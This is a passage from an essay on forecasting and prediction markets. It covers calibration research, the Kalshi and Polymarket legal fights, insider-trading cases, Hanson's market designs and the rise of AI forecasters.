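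In other wagers, only reputation is at stake. In early 2022 Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 above 16%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put it below 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, an onlooker who had trusted both men's views equally should now favour Yudkowsky's, but only by about two to one.

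Many members wrote down probabilities and checked them later. PredictionBook, a free website from the company that built LessWrong's software, let users enter predictions with a date and a percentage, and showed them how often, for example, their 70% predictions came true. Scott Alexander published a list of predictions each year from 2014 and graded them in public. Checking predictions provides the feedback that the Sequences lacked, but slowly. A perfectly calibrated person who makes twenty predictions at 90% will still get four or more wrong about 13% of the time, so one year of casual forecasting is weak evidence of how well calibrated someone is.

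AI has made it easy to grade the predictions of people who never volunteered to be scored. The Prediction Archive, a public database, uses it to find and grade tens of thousands of old predictions. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, was surprised to find himself ranked first in the world. He warned readers to treat the numbers cautiously, because some of the statements the database counts as predictions seem to be about current events.

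### Forecasting without a market

Manifold is a play-money market where anyone can write a question. It opened around the start of 2022 with an early grant that Alexander arranged. The asker puts up some of their own play money, and traders win it by moving the price in the right direction. Among popular sites, Manifold comes closest to what Hanson proposed, although askers give up very little because the money isn't real.

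Metaculus, a forecasting site that physicists founded in 2015, combines users' probability estimates without running a market and awards each user points for accuracy. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* presents the site as a remedy for pundits who make bold claims and are never held accountable for them.

This method is closer to that of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting political experts' predictions in the 1980s to find out what kind of person judges well. Hanson would leave that to a market. From 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which did so well that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years, including a George Mason team that used Hanson's combinatorial market.

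The project also tested a market against polls. Atanasov, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* that more than 2,400 people made forecasts on 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them either to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the combined probability away from 50%. This last step is the right correction when people hold independent evidence. Berger (2017), in a university account of the experiment, notes that economists would probably have expected the market to do better.

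*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that who made the forecasts mattered much more than whether they were collected through a market or a poll. With either method, small groups of people with the best records beat crowds three times their size. The same researchers found that Hanson's logarithmic rule was more accurate than an order book, especially on questions that attracted little trading. This is good evidence that the rule does what he designed it to do.

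Tetlock's results have also been overstated. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the studies, disputes the popular claim that his best forecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. Part of the gap arose because the project had a better method of combining forecasts than the analysts' internal market, which had little trading. When ordinary forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts.

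IARPA wanted answers and paid for them, which is half of Hanson's proposal. But it found that it could buy them without a market.

### The exchanges and the law

Real-money trading developed mostly outside the rationalist community. American regulators sued Intrade, an Irish exchange, in 2012, and it closed the next year. Polymarket opened in 2020 on a cryptocurrency network, and its founder, Shayne Coplan, has named Hanson's papers as an inspiration. Kalshi's founders, who came from finance, obtained federal approval before opening in July 2021.

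Trading then rose from millions to billions of dollars a month, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026) puts the 2025 total at $44 billion, and *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market* (Recht, 2026) reports that trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew fivefold in 2026.

Sport accounts for most of the trading. Alexander's column gave its share as 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. A later count in Asterisk (2026) puts sport at roughly 90% on Kalshi, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together at over 80% on Polymarket. Michigan Public's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) puts sport at 80% or more of a typical week's trading across the platforms.

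American states regulate gambling, and the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates futures. The prediction market company Kalshi argues that a contract on a football match is a "swap", a financial contract that only the federal government can regulate, and that state gambling laws therefore don't apply to it. The commission, which saw little use for idea futures in the 1990s, now sides with Kalshi.

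Federal appeals courts disagree about Kalshi's sports contracts. In April 2026 one held, by two votes to one, that Kalshi would probably win against New Jersey (Bloomberg Government, *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win*, 2026). On 28 August another ruled unanimously for Nevada and against Kalshi (Finance Magnates, *Federal Courts Now Disagree on Kalshi’s Sports Contracts*). New Jersey then asked the Supreme Court to decide. Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, lists the request's supporters, including a Native American tribe and the National Football League.

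Vladeck (2026) reports in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that by 9 November, three appeals courts had split two to one and three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court. In late October, a day after the federal commission sued to stop Utah from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, the state charged the company and its two founders with felonies. Minnesota had already passed a law making prediction markets a crime.

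In 2008 Hanson, Ledyard, Tetlock, the economist Justin Wolfers and eighteen other scholars asked the commission, in the journal Science, to give prediction markets a legal safe harbour, arguing that the markets would improve business and government decisions. Recht complains that gambling companies now use their arguments to escape state law. The complaint is fair for sports betting, since no government decision depends on the result of a match.

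### A million forecasts

An exchange that serves gamblers may still produce good probabilities. In the largest test so far, published in the journal PNAS in 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University checked the calibration of 1,014,122 forecasts collected over ten years from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered twelve subjects and ranged from hours to years ahead.

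The forecasts were well calibrated. According to the abstract, which Tabarrok quotes with approval in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, and this broad pattern held across platforms and many subjects. Since Manifold uses play money and Metaculus uses none, good calibration evidently doesn't require cash. An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, stresses that calibration appears early, while information is still scarce. The Israeli site NEWSru.co.il reports in *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) that forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate later mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

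The forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections, which are some of the areas where people most want to use them. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) also found, from 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, that calibration depends on the subject.

Such errors are odd on a real-money exchange, because a trader who knows their direction can profit from them. The interest traders give up while they wait may explain the errors about war. Suppose a contract trades at 10 cents but is worth 8. A trader who bets against it ties up 90 cents to gain 2 on average, while 90 cents in a savings account at 4% would earn 3.6 cents in a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, she is better off leaving the price wrong. But this doesn't explain why election forecasts are too low, since buying an underpriced contract for 10 cents ties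 up only 10 cents.

### What calibration leaves out

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, finds the excitement over calibration annoying. In a sport without draws, a market that gave every team 50% would be perfectly calibrated and as useless as the same forecast of rain every morning. Decker prefers the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the score splits into three parts:

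$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are, and is 0.25 here. The table compares the useless market with one that gives every favourite an 80% chance and every underdog 20%, when favourites actually win 75% of the time.

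| | Always 50% | 80% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The market in the last column is slightly overconfident and so worse calibrated, but it is clearly the one to consult. Decker is right that calibration alone is a weak standard, but the Tel Aviv study also found that resolution improved as events approached. By Decker's own calculations, markets consistently beat the other forecasts he compared them with, except other betting markets on sport. Markets on geopolitics also did better than a university's statistical forecast of combat deaths.

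Decker then asked whether more money makes prices more accurate. He used lucky wins on Polymarket to test this, because comparing large markets with small ones can't answer the question. People bet on what interests them, and interesting events may be harder or easier to predict. On Polymarket he could follow individual accounts, and he saw that winners spend much of their winnings on the kinds of market they already trade in. If someone who bets on New York weather wins an even bet on an election, the weather markets receive extra money for a reason unrelated to the weather. Decker found that these windfalls did not change prices in the short run, and so did not change accuracy. He thinks traders who expect a bigger market may still invest in better forecasts, which his test would miss.

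The Asterisk essay found a link between trading volume and accuracy, but only in markets that lasted 90 days or more. This fits Decker's guess, since research is worthwhile only in a long market. It could also mean that bettors prefer long-running questions with predictable answers.

Comparisons with other forecasters don't show that the exchanges are clearly more accurate. Dubach cites a Federal Reserve paper in which Kalshi's prices on the day before each interest-rate meeting since 2022 correctly predicted the decision, but by then the decision is seldom a surprise. Karvetski, in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, reports that Good Judgment's professional forecasters beat Polymarket on central banks. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber 2026) covers 1,141 questions on a much smaller exchange that began with play money.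 Karvetski and Servan-Schreiber both work for companies that sell forecasts, so their choice of comparison deserves some suspicion. But Servan-Schreiber has reported a similar result before, from a contest on American football in which a play-money market finished sixth and its real-money rival eighth among nearly two thousand forecasters.

### Who pays for the price

A Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts found that about 3% of traders produce the market's accuracy, while the majority "funds it" (Direct Message News, *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts*, 2026). These losing traders expected to win, unlike the foundation in Hanson's neutrino story, which lost money to well-informed traders because it wanted to know something.

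Hanson also expected foolish bettors to lose money, so this does not refute him. But it does change which questions get accurate prices, because gamblers choose questions that entertain them, whereas a foundation can subsidise any question it likes.

The Asterisk essay is an attempt to measure the result. Its author built Google's current internal prediction market, was chief technology officer of Metaculus, and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts. He began with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, and judged 6,797 of them, or 3.5%, potentially useful to somebody who wasn't betting. Trading in these peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and has since fallen to about $466 million. Trading on sport and cryptocurrency boomed in the meantime, but the gamblers' money has not spread to the potentially useful markets.

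He thinks the best of them warn about risks, especially war. He counts 2,821 such markets. Energy traders and shipping companies can use the prices, which they often read in the news. He also values the markets on tariffs, but markets on disease have done badly. When Kalshi opened during the pandemic, it offered weekly questions on cases and vaccinations, as experts had recommended. They drew about $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week at the end of 2021, and the new Omicron variant pushed cases above that level. He found no hospital system or health agency that had adopted the forecasts.

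Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, with $b$ set at $10,000, a yes-or-no question that starts at 50% costs its sponsor at most $6,931. That is a trivial sum for a health ministry, so cost can't be what has stopped institutions from subsidising markets. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts for free over ten years, with very little effect on institutions. It has also tried conditional questions on policies, but no decision-makers used them. Few organisations seem to want a public forecast that might contradict them.

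Recht argues that the whole defence of prediction markets rests on a false comparison with corn futures. A food company buys corn futures to protect itself against a bad harvest, and speculators trade with it. Prediction markets have speculators but hardly anyone with a comparable risk to hedge. Hanson named idea futures after corn futures, so the criticism applies directly to his proposal. Recht goes too far when he denies that the prices are probabilities "in any reasonable sense", because evidence from a million forecasts shows that many of them can be read as probabilities.

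Science, where Hanson began, still has few such markets. *Kalshi Defends Plan to Bet on Lives of Cancer Patients* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Kalshi announced contracts on whether drug trials will succeed and had to defend the plan against charges of betting on patients' lives. On LessWrong, *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science* (Klett, 2026) returns to the broad questions that no single result can settle. Klett would let scientists profit by trading on their own experiments, provided they commit the profits to bets on a wider claim in whichever direction the results point. The contract on the wider claim never expires, and its price should reflect where traders expect future evidence to lead. This design needs no judge, but it also lacks the payout that ties an ordinary contract's price to the outcome, so if experiments stop, the price depends only on what the next buyer will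 pay.

### Insiders and tampering

In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket user won about $400,000 by betting that the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, would soon lose power. American forces captured Maduro hours after some of the bets. In April federal prosecutors charged a soldier who had helped to plan the raid, alleging that he bet $33,000 using classified intelligence. That week Kalshi fined three political candidates for betting on their own races, according to Fortune's *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (2026). Israel had already indicted two people over bets that used classified information. Kalshi and Polymarket now bar politicians, athletes and employees from some contracts on which they might have inside information.

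Hanson thinks such rules miss the purpose of a market. Forbes' *Why Prediction Markets Need Insider Trading* (2026) reports his view that prediction markets need bets on inside information to work, since insiders make prices more accurate. He conceded to Fortune that some organisations need secrets while the wider world wants to know them, and said that society should not "go to either extreme". He did not dispute that the soldier's bet endangered the mission. He added that insider trading is rampant on Wall Street, and that if prediction markets exploit people, ordinary financial markets do so "in exactly the same way".

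The comparison is only a partial defence, because Wall Street's regulators at least forbid insider trading. Accurate prices are also valuable only if they help somebody make a decision, and when a price jumps before a secret raid, the person best placed to use it is the target. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, makes this complaint about the exchanges in general. Bets on the opposition leader María Corina Machado also surged hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, as Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports, but nobody had a decision to make that required the news a few hours early.

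Wolfers changed his mind in July 2026. In *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026), he describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 by betting on what the president would say. Ordinary traders who fear they are betting against someone like that will leave, and the market can stop working. Wolfers still believes the odds beat polls and pundits at predicting elections, but he now thinks companies are using economists' ideas "to create a backdoor sportsbook". As a teenager he worked for bookmakers at Australian racetracks, and he once placed a first five-dollar bet for a colleague who didn't gamble. Six months later the colleague was betting thousands on a race and stealing from his family.

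Hanson's work on market design offers a different answer to the teleprompter problem from the one he gave Fortune. Fear of insiders deters other traders, which is the thin market problem he designed the market scoring rule to solve. In a sponsored market, the insider takes money from an organisation that has agreed to pay for what he knows, whereas on Kalshi he takes it from a stranger who has made no such agreement. The argument for letting insiders trade is therefore much stronger in the markets Hanson designed than in the ones that exist.

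It does not cover people who change the outcome. Servan-Schreiber, in an article in Jewish World Review, mentions manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) treats "corruption-prone" contracts as a problem separate from insider trading. This is right, because a bettor who tampers with a thermometer makes the price accurate but leaves people with worse information. Hanson's own safeguard was to limit stakes, and the Policy Analysis Market would not have allowed a win anywhere near $400,000.

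Hanson has also blamed the backlash on elites who dislike markets because "they're not in the control of proper people". He made the remark to Bloomberg, and *Prediction Markets Don’t Forecast. They Bet. Here’s Why That Matters* quotes it in order to attack it. His explanation does not fit a state that wants to tax and license bets on football, though it may fit the senators of 2003. His long-term aim is still decision markets that guide companies, governments and individuals, according to *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, 2026).

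### AI forecasters

Many rationalists had stopped worrying about the exchanges by then. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes a year in which prediction markets became a huge industry while his circle talked about AI instead. One founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him, and points out that forecasters had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027.

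AI forecasting improved quickly. GPT-4 did worse than the human crowd in a 2023 tournament. In January 2024 the Asterisk author's company entered AI forecasters in a play-money market, where they outperformed most human traders using models that now look primitive. Trading profits are persuasive evidence because every dollar came from someone who disagreed, but founders whose programs lost money are less likely to talk about it. Tests that show the AI the current market price are harder to interpret, since a program can score well by copying the price.

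The Asterisk author expects people to ask a chatbot instead of looking up a market price, even if the chatbot's forecast is less accurate, because it can also explain the history and suggest what to do. He sells AI forecasts, but his reasoning is plausible. For a small fee, a shipping company can ask about its own route and cargo, a question too narrow to attract any traders. But unlike a private answer, a market price is visible to everyone, so a minister who ignores it may have to explain why.
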